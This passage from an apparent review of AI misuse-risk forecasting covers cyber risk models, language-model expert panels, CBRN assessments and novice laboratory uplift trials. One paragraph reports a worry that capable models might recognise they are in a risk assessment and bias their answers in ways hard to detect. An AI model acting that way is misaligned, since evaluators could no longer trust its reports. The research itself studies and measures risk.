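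*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares the scenarios by how many times larger the expected loss becomes with AI. It gives no total for all cybercrime because its nine narrow scenarios cover only part of it. With the best AI of late 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur email fraud. The expected loss rose further in the models' forecasts for an AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks used, Cybench and BountyBench (which consists of real software flaws). AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor in the formula accounted for most of the increase.

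In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. One reason was that the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead or slow down attackers in some ways. The other was a side effect of the arithmetic. For quantities such as the size of a ransom, the researchers calculate the mean as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Part of the apparent fall in risk arose because the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For example, a baseline estimate with a most likely value of 10 and a range of 2 to 100 has a mean of about 24. If a simulated expert then says that with AI the most likely value is 12, with a range of 5 to 20, the mean falls to about 12 even though the most likely value has gone up.

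Human experts were not always consistent either. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose guesses are far from everyone else's also have reason to give wider ranges, and some widened theirs much more than others, so 80% confidence may not mean the same thing from one expert to another.

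#### Small differences that multiply

The researchers could compare human and simulated experts on the small-company ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the estimates, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large using the human experts' estimates as using the simulated experts'.

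This can happen because the model multiplies the estimates together. If one panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the loss per attack are each half of another panel's, its total is an eighth as large. The human total also had a long upper tail, so a few very high estimates pulled up the mean. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions and considers them more useful for comparing scenarios.

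### Language models as the panel

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested more thoroughly whether language models can stand in for experts. They gave one language model five roles: a network defender, an analyst of malicious software, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. In each role, the model produced an estimate with reasons. It then acted as mediator, summarising the answers without attributing them, and revised its estimate in each role. Rerunning the ransomware panel with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took about eleven minutes and cost $11.

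No one knows the answers to most questions in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on something they could check. They hid an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from other agents' scores. Predictions by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about five or six percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other scores. The predictions became much worse when the researchers hid the agents' names, so the panels were using knowledge about the agents. The panels' stated ranges were less reliable and contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

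#### How closely they matched the pilot

Lorenz and Fritz then asked their panels the pilot's five questions. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either group and differed from Group A by 12.8 points.

GPT-5.1 therefore matched one group of humans well, but it must have differed from Group B by at least 11.6 points on average (16.6 − 5.0). SaferAI's simulated experts, built on a different language model, were closer to the more cautious humans. When human experts are this divided, two sets of simulated experts can each agree with some of them while disagreeing with each other.

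The five roles also add less variety than five people would. In the ransomware questions, estimates from different roles played by the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points before the mediator's summary and by 0.5 afterwards. Estimates from the same role played by the two language models still differed by 4.4 points after the summary. Using several language models is therefore a better way to get a second opinion than adding roles.

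The panels disagreed most about quantities with no natural upper limit. The table shows the median answers for the most capable AI in the ransomware study.

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts (product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

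All three panels predicted more attacks, but Claude Opus 4.1's total is 13 times the human experts' total. The written reasons from both language models included similar obstacles, such as law enforcement and a limited market for criminals' services. Those reasons do not explain why Claude Opus 4.1's estimate of the number of attackers was so much higher.

#### The $165,000 misunderstanding

One large disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the ransomware worksheet. According to the worksheet, victims pay in 30% of successful attacks, and the average payment, when they pay, is $550,000. The experts had to estimate the average ransom in AI-assisted attacks, but it was unclear whether to include attacks in which the victim pays nothing.

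If those attacks count, the average for 100 successful attacks comes from 30 payments of $550,000 and 70 of zero. The total is $16.5 million, or $165,000 per attack:

0.3 × $550,000 + 0.7 × $0 = $165,000.

Four of the five roles on each language model's panel started from $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. The language models had mostly answered a different question, which made them seem to expect much smaller ransoms. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask only about cases in which the victim pays, every role's estimate for the weakest AI was within 6% of $550,000.

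The correct number depends on whether the model includes the payment rate elsewhere. If it does, the correct number is $550,000, because starting from $165,000 would apply the 30% rate twice and reduce the expected ransom to $49,500. Otherwise, the correct number is $165,000, and using $550,000 would overstate the expected ransom more than threefold.

Discussion made the error worse on one panel. A single Claude Opus 4.1 role had started from $550,000 and estimated $575,000. When the mediator's summary showed that the others' estimates were much lower, the role cut its own to $275,000 because it was an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1 role kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. A narrower spread after discussion can therefore mean that the panel has persuaded its best-informed member to abandon the right answer.

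### What decomposition gains and loses

The ransom example also shows the main advantage of splitting a question up, because Lorenz and Fritz could trace a strange result to one line of a worksheet and fix it. Nobody could have found the mistake if each panel had given only a figure for total losses. A reader who disagrees with a probability in a SaferAI model can replace it and recalculate the loss, which isn't possible with an NCSC judgement that AI will "almost certainly" increase attacks. Two models may also give different totals but rank the same defence as the one that would reduce losses most. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement may matter more for decisions than the exact total.

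#### Missing routes

A model includes only the routes to a successful attack that its builders thought of. SaferAI's method allows for a term covering unknown routes, but the researchers set it to zero for simplicity. They also favour types of attack that have been common in the past, although AI might make new ones possible. The formula is particularly unsuited to attacks that nobody attempts today, because it multiplies a baseline of zero and so always gives zero.

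Jackson and colleagues report that, for this reason, many current estimates may be lower bounds on the total risk. Such an estimate can help a government choose between defences, but it is weak evidence that an AI system is safe. But other simplifications raise the estimates. SaferAI's models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not improve in response. A model can therefore leave out whole types of attack and still overstate the danger from those it includes.

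#### Steps that rise and fall together

AI's gains at different steps of an attack are likely to arrive together, which can greatly change the estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is very useful, in which case each of three steps succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise, each succeeds 10% of the time. Each step succeeds 50% of the time on average, so a model that treats the steps as unrelated gives an overall chance of 0.5³, or 12.5%. The correct figure is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

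SaferAI reduces this problem by tying the estimates to a stated level of AI ability and by drawing all the values in each simulation from the same expert, so that one expert's optimism about AI carries through every step. But the models do not link the number of attackers to the probability of success, even though more criminals would presumably attack if attacks worked more often. Adding every possible link is impractical, because ten inputs form 45 pairs and experts would have to estimate the connection within each pair with hardly any data.

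#### Errors that multiply

Errors in separate inputs partly cancel out if some inputs are too high and others too low, but they compound if the inputs are all too high or all too low. Multiplying six inputs that are each 30% too high gives a result 4.8 times what it should be (1.3⁶). Errors could easily be in the same direction when the same few experts estimate every input and share a view of how useful AI is.

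SaferAI asks experts for a plausible range around the average loss. Its researchers think this probably understates the risk when rare, extreme losses are possible, so they recommend modelling extreme events separately.

### Does agreement show accuracy?

Agreement with human experts is not strong evidence that simulated panels are accurate, because no one knows whether the experts are right. In the pilot, the two human groups differed by 34 percentage points on the hardest puzzle, so at least one group must have been far from the right answer. The language models were also trained on reports and articles by security specialists, so they may repeat mistakes that those specialists share. The evaluation is not fully independent, because Fritz also co-authored the study of nine attack scenarios.

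The benchmark test is better evidence, because the panels' predictions could have been wrong and mostly were not. But predicting one AI agent's score from the scores of similar agents is much easier than predicting how criminals will use tools that do not exist yet. Lorenz and Fritz also reran a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Across their three comparisons with human experts, the language models generally agreed most closely with the experts when the answer was near a known baseline, and diverged from them when it required a long extrapolation, as most questions about future AI attacks do.

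Jackson and colleagues add that using AI models to estimate the dangers of AI is circular. More capable models may recognise that they are part of a risk assessment, and their answers could be biased in ways that are hard to detect. The researchers suggest combining automated estimates with human oversight and more rigorous validation.

SaferAI hopes to test its method by publishing predictions before the results of uplift trials are known. Real attacks could also provide a test. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in the number of ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. The prediction is for attacks in which the criminals both lock the data and threaten to publish it. The researchers expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice, so its absence would count against the model. They would still have to work out how much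 of any rise was due to AI, because AI models and the methods of attackers and defenders would all have changed in the meantime.

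## Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Most of the forecasts and risk models concern biological weapons and cyberattacks. Experts have studied chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons much less, so a warning that AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons may rest almost entirely on evidence about biological weapons.

### One abbreviation for four kinds of weapon

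Several of the assessments described earlier have a broad scope but much narrower evidence:

| Assessment | Stated scope | Where the published evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| DHS report, 2024 | All CBRN threats | Mostly biology and chemistry |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4, 2025 | CBRN weapons | A planning trial about biological weapons |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons | Mostly biology |
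| MIT and Queensland Delphi study, 2026 | Cyberattacks and all kinds of weapons | One combined estimate |

Some recent sources leave out radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. The higher threshold that Anthropic applied to its 2026 models covers only chemical and biological weapons.

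The category is useful for organising a response, since the same officials often deal with all four threats and a company can use similar filters against them. It is a poor guide to whether evidence about one threat applies to another. Findings about biology probably apply in part to chemistry, because both require laboratory skill, and a model that can troubleshoot one kind of experiment may be able to troubleshoot another. They apply much less to nuclear weapons, where the hardest part is obtaining material that very few organisations can produce. The possible harm also differs between threats, which is one reason the specialists in the IST survey worried more about biology than about chemistry.

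### Chemical weapons

The most detailed public assessment comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. Its scientific advisers have followed AI for more than a decade. On 1 January 2025 a temporary working group began a one-year study of what AI means for the treaty.

During 2025 the OPCW's leadership mostly urged its advisers to keep monitoring AI. According to the OPCW's record of an April meeting, the Director-General called AI a priority but asked the advisers to keep a broad perspective. In a later response to them, published in June, he said that new technologies needed "close and continuous examination" because AI was fundamentally reshaping fields such as organic chemistry.

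The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the working group's conclusions. The group's 15 members came from 14 countries and included scientific advisers to the organisation, academics, and people from the technology and chemical industries. The group heard 26 presentations, ten of them from its own members, and met in full three times. The OPCW published accounts of these meetings, including *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). Four subgroups studied different subjects, and the whole group then agreed the findings by consensus. The European Union and the United States paid for the work and China hosted one meeting, so readers have less reason to suspect that a single government steered it. Like the National Academies' committee, the group included no probabilities in its findings.

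#### What the working group concluded

The group thinks highly toxic chemicals have historically been hard to produce illegally because producers need tacit knowledge and access to ingredients, specialised equipment and suppliers. It does not say which of these matters most.

According to the assessment, AI can already make the planning easier and faster, because software can suggest how to make a chemical. But someone would still need the ingredients and the skill to handle them.

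The group is more tentative about the physical work, where it worries mainly about how the technology will develop. Automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but they are becoming more standardised and easier to use remotely. A customer who combined one with planning software might not need to handle chemicals or operate equipment. Authorities that watch for suspicious purchases would then see only part of what was happening. The group cites a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations offering remote laboratories, and a review that found the security concerns appeared manageable if people acted early.

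#### The 2022 drug-discovery demonstration

Much of the concern about AI and chemical weapons goes back to *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, which Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published in 2022. According to the OPCW group, the researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic. Some were related to known chemical weapons. This showed that software built to help find safe medicines could search for poisons instead, but not that the predictions were right, that anyone could make the molecules, or that they would work as weapons. Because the researchers were specialists, the demonstration also could not measure what a novice would gain. The group nevertheless concludes that such models can reduce the expertise needed to identify dangerous chemicals. That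 is plausible, but testing it would require comparing people with and without the software. An attacker may also have little use for thousands of new candidates when dangerous chemicals are already known and the hard part is producing them.

#### How strong the evidence is

The OPCW group's study of chemistry relies partly on evidence from biology. The group writes that AI may make advanced chemical capabilities more accessible to people with limited technical backgrounds, and cites a paper about AI and synthetic biology. It acknowledges that its suggestions for testing chemistry software draw on an analysis of biological design tools. Its discussion of misuse cites no trial comparing people who had AI with people who did not, so its conclusion about novices is an informed judgement that nobody has yet tested directly.

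Axios' *DHS* (2024) reports that DHS found high failure rates and invented answers in some chemical and biological models. DHS expected further development to make them more accurate, but some AI experts thought certain errors would be harder to fix. After two years of rapid progress, this finding is probably less relevant, but assessing today's tools would require new tests.

The OPCW group finished its work in December 2025, before the release of the models that Anthropic assessed in 2026. Only three experts judged how much one of those models, Claude Mythos 5.1, could help with chemical weapons.

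The group thought that no single assessment could stay sufficient for long, and its first recommendation was continued monitoring. It also wanted the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell chemical planning software, especially those that do not check who their users are, and to work with governments on a list of warning signs. The OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, so it would have to persuade these companies to cooperate. Half of the 16 recommendations are about the OPCW's own use of AI for tasks such as training inspectors, checking governments' declarations and finding dangerous chemicals before an attacker does.

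### Nuclear weapons

According to the Department of Energy's *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE*, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) leads the US government's testing of advanced AI models for nuclear and radiological risk. The NNSA is the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop others from acquiring such weapons. The department does not give any results from the testing.

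Anthropic reports in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that the NNSA began assessing the company's models in April 2024. Information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private company would struggle to evaluate the nuclear risks of its models alone. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, which summarises a WIRED article, the agency tested successive versions of Claude on a cloud system approved for top secret work to find out whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear risks.

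The NNSA's specialists are unusually well placed to do this because they can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge. A university physicist may not know whether an answer would help a real weapons programme. The agency may have had more than one reason for the work. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership as a search for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings. If that is right, the agency was also a possible user of the product it was testing.

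#### What the 96% measures

Anthropic, the NNSA and the national laboratories built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. It was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. CDO Magazine (2025) reports that the developers used the NNSA's list of risk indicators and tested the classifier on 300 artificial prompts, so 96% accuracy means about 12 mistakes.

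The figure measures how well a filter sorts conversations, not how often people ask Claude for help with nuclear weapons or how much an unfiltered answer would help them. It also does not separate the worrying conversations that the filter misses from the harmless ones that it flags. The list of indicators does contain expert judgement, because the agency's specialists had to decide what should cause concern. But they could have wanted a filter because their tests alarmed them, or because it was an easy precaution against something they considered unlikely.

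#### Materials, knowledge and time

A sceptic quoted by Briefly calls nuclear weapons "a solved problem". The basic science is 80 years old, and North Korea built a bomb without help from AI. On this view, knowledge is no longer the main barrier, at least for a determined state. Governments can still control fissile material, which a nuclear explosion requires.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of that control. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of obtaining enough material and, if it does, a 10% chance of building a working weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in 100,000. If AI doubles the group's chance of building a weapon from the material to 20%, the overall chance rises to 1 in 50,000. Governments could cancel that increase by guarding the material well enough to halve the group's chance of obtaining it.

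The argument is weaker for a state that can produce its own material. North Korea's success shows that a country can build nuclear weapons without AI, but AI might still save such a country time. The NNSA's weapons work suggests that the savings could be large. NNSA (2026) announced that it had used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to develop a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide on a "sharply compressed timeline" and at lower cost. The Department of Energy also thinks AI may make it possible to field new weapon systems much faster.

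These statements concern a country with decades of data, experienced designers and its own weapons laboratories. A state just starting a weapons programme has none of these, and AI might help it much less. A flight test vehicle is also only one part of a weapons programme, and the announcement does not separate AI's contribution from that of the other technologies. Still, the example is a reason not to judge nuclear risk only by what a chatbot can tell a novice.

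Arms-control specialists have commented more openly than the NNSA. In *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that both biological and nuclear risks require new rules. They begin with restrictions that AI companies introduced because of hacking and the possible misuse of chemistry or biology. They observe that companies usually learn about serious risks long before governments can respond. This is partly reversed for nuclear weapons, because Anthropic needed a government agency to tell it which answers were dangerous.

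### Building a weapon and deciding to use one

Many experts who discuss AI and nuclear weapons are concerned with how nuclear-armed countries might use AI to detect an attack, advise leaders or control their forces. A faulty warning or bad advice could contribute to a nuclear war even if AI does not help anyone build a new weapon.

Forty-two people answered the nuclear weapons part of the IST survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, more than answered the part on biology and chemistry, but the questions were mainly about command, warning and deterrence. The answers are therefore weak evidence about weapons development, however expert the respondents were. A respondent could be very worried about AI in a warning system and still think that a chatbot would be useless to a country trying to build its first bomb. In the survey's foreword, Shanahan and Reiner write that policy has kept AI out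 of launch decisions, even as armed forces use it more for sensing, warning and advice.

Tests of AI models can cause the same confusion. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark, developed with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, for how models respond to nuclear policy questions. Its developers do not think AI should make nuclear decisions, and note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control. A model's answers on deterrence could matter a great deal to a government that relies on its advice, but they do not show that it can help design a weapon.

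### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The best-known example is the "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives. Very little appears to have been published on how AI might affect such weapons. The Department of Energy has stated that the NNSA tests models for radiological risk, but the statement includes no findings. The DHS report and the Delphi study covered radiological weapons, but neither provides a separate public estimate of how AI changes the risk.

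The main obstacle to building a radiological weapon is probably getting enough suitable radioactive material. Such a weapon is also technically simpler than a nuclear one, so an AI adviser may have less to add. This is a reasonable inference from how the weapons differ, but it can't replace an assessment by people who know how such plots have developed. An AI model might, for example, affect the planning of an attack more than the building of the weapon.

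The harm threshold may also have kept radiological weapons out of forecasts. These weapons are generally expected to kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion or a severe epidemic, though cleaning up a city could be enormously expensive. A question about attacks with more than 100,000 deaths would miss most of that damage, so forecasters would need a separate question with a financial threshold to estimate it.

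### Why the public record is thin

One explanation for the limited research on nuclear and radiological weapons is that experts consider these risks smaller because governments control the materials. Companies' and researchers' attention to biology fits this view. If better advice cannot help an attacker get the materials, which is the main obstacle, researchers with limited time have good reason to study something else.

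But the lack of published warnings does not mean that experts have found the risk to be low. The NNSA has tested several generations of Claude, and the government has made the agency responsible for testing other advanced models. The tests may be a routine precaution, but they show that officials have not dismissed the question. Controls on materials also do much less to constrain states, which may be able to produce what they need.

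Classification is probably why the NNSA has not published its nuclear results. The agency works with secret information on secret computer systems, and even a list of the questions a model answered correctly could help a weapons programme. If the NNSA would withhold its results whether they were reassuring or alarming, their absence is not evidence either way about how much AI could help develop nuclear weapons.

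Secrecy only partly explains the lack of public evidence. Chemical weapons are also a sensitive subject, but the OPCW published its assessment of them by describing the risks in general terms. Assessments of chemical weapons seem to be limited more by a shortage of trials and specialists than by classification. For radiological weapons, there is too little evidence to say whether experts have studied the risk in secret or mostly neglected it.

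The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Outside researchers may avoid nuclear questions because they expect access to nuclear materials to determine whether someone can build a weapon, and because they cannot see the information needed to check. That leaves the work almost entirely to specialists who can see the information but cannot publish the details. The NNSA could reduce the problem by stating how many models it has tested, whether its level of concern has changed between model generations and how confident it is. British intelligence analysts already publish similar judgements about cyberattacks without revealing their sources.

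## Expert predictions compared with later results

Outsiders cannot check most expert judgements about nuclear weapons because the relevant information is classified. In biology and computer security, a few predictions can now be compared with public results. They concern AI models' test scores, novices' success in a laboratory and the discovery of software flaws.

### A virology test passed years early

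The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, covering basic facts, visual judgement and tacit knowledge, eWeek reports. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). PhD-level virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, the news site OODA Loop reports, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%.

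In its 2025 epidemic study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. That is a higher standard than beating the average virologist, because team members can pool their knowledge and only the top team counts. The median respondent thought no model would meet it until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, which had helped create the test, then compared o3 with the teams. They found that o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed and more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

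The gap was so short that the participants had partly misjudged models that already existed or were nearly finished. Models had been improving quickly for some time. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and the top score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. The participants could not have seen this comparison, but plotting similar scores would have given them good reason to expect an earlier date.

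Although the median forecast was "after 2030", some participants may have thought a pass in 2025 was possible. Someone who gave it a 10% chance would have been surprised by the result but not proved wrong. The 68 forecasts also don't amount to 68 separate failures, since all the participants were predicting the same event from much the same evidence. Still, this was probably not the only miss. Most experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the Forecasting Research Institute thinks models have probably already reached another of them, strong answers to long written questions about biological risk.

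One of the researchers behind a later laboratory trial pointed out, in a post published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), that while models scored below experts on the test, a company could use the result to help rule out danger. A score above the experts does not establish that a model is dangerous. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about models. The harder tasks still do, and recent gains have come mostly on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks.

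### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, where a novice has to ask the model the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and do the work by hand. The study took place at Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI tools, and the other could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with their safety classifiers turned off.

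The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but no instructions for the tasks. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

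Three core tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Success in all three was the trial's main measure. Five of the 76 people with only the internet managed it, and so did four of the 77 with AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the results task by task:

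| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with effects ranging from a cut of about three quarters in novices' success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. With one more success in the AI group, both groups would have had the same number of successes.

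The secondary results slightly favour AI. Across all participants, no single task showed a statistically significant difference, though cell growing came close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. The AI group also mastered cell growing about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped somewhat, but not enough to get many more people through the whole sequence.

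#### What the trial could not detect

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The real rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed about 250 to 300 people in each group. Recruiting on that scale is possible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers invited more than 7,000 people to a study of a pre-release model and got 527 usable teams across the four CBRN domains. But eight weeks in a laboratory is a lot to ask of volunteers, and the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year.

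The trial could also overstate or understate what people could do with AI in a real attempt. Participants were given a laboratory and every material they needed, and they did the tasks separately, so even the nine who succeeded did not show that they could run a project alone. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and an attacker with more time might learn to use AI better. METR's post adds that other people may need months to build tools that bring out what a new model can do. The post leaves open whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real effect.

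Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### What 77 forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. The table shows their median answers, with the differences and ratios calculated from those medians.

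| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The trial was small, so some gaps between forecast and result may be due to chance. By Wilson's method, the four successes among novices with AI are consistent with a true success rate of about 2% to 13%. The overall forecast of 27% was therefore much too high, and the superforecasters' 16% was also too high. The five successes among novices without AI are consistent with a rate of about 3% to 14%. That range includes the overall forecast of 12% and the superforecasters' 8%, but not the virologists' 30%.

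Which group did best depends on the measure. The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, but they expected AI to double success, while the virologists expected it to raise success by only a third. The virologists' main mistake was to think that nearly a third of novices could do the work with the internet alone. This is surprising because virologists know the work best, and particularly since sceptics about AI and weapons often stress how hard such skills are to learn.

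None of these group differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was the gap between the virologists' forecasts of the AI group's success and everyone else's (*p* = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew their sample at random, the superforecasters had the lowest forecasts, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, in more than 75% of the draws. This is some evidence for the ranking, but it comes from only 17 virologists and a single trial.

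Like the forecasters, the trial's designers overestimated the effect, and as a result the trial had too few participants. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. The error may therefore have less to do with AI than with a general tendency to expect interventions to work.

#### How the result changed the outbreak forecasts

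Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A small change makes sense because the trial tested mid-2025 models on novices, while most of the risk in 2028 could come from better models, trained biologists or accidents, which the question also covered. The forecasters did think such trials matter. When they imagined a future trial in which half the novices with AI succeeded, their median forecast was 1.3%.

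### Bad advice and better models

The result seemed to support the view that hands-on skill is the real barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a partly different explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks and looked closely at the DNA task. Participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before starting the physical work, and someone can do that planning entirely at a computer.

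Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, because the right pieces were among the materials they requested. Many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used them. According to the notebooks, only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded at the physical work, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29 who had a workable plan.

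Much of what looked like clumsiness may therefore have been bad planning, and the models had often given wrong advice. The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because people with a bad plan might have failed at the lab work anyway. People who planned well may also have worked more carefully. Still, the finding matters for forecasts, because developers can correct a model's advice faster than people can learn manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

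Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The trial gives this warning some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But few novices in either group completed the other two core tasks, so inexperience was still a considerable obstacle during the eight-week trial.

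Repeating the trial with current models would show how much their better advice helps. Active Site intends to repeat its study, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described greater uplift as a possible finding of future trials. Parry and colleagues have already collected predictions for such a repeat. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, close to the 5.2% the forecasters had just seen. These forecasts may be too low, the opposite of their earlier mistake, because the forecasters did not know how much of the failure came from errors that newer models would avoid.

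### The British cyber forecasts and the events of 2026

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did not give numerical forecasts of AI's effect on cyberattacks, so its judgements are harder to score. In January 2024 it expected research into software flaws to keep relying on human expertise, but by May 2025 it expected AI to matter more there than in any other area.

The later judgement looks right so far. In April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a leap in hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in discovering them. The NCSC had treated discovery and exploitation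 as one development, so its forecast cannot be scored separately on each.

The 2024 assessment seems to have underestimated the pace of progress. Mythos Preview does not strictly refute it, because the model appeared about three months after the assessment's two-year period ended. Better evidence comes from within that period, when the finalists' AI systems in DARPA's contest together found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software.

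Epoch AI's seven-month figure measures departure from a trend line, while the five-year error on the virology test measures departure from people's expectations. Despite that difference, the contrast suggests that anyone forecasting AI's scores should start by extending past scores.

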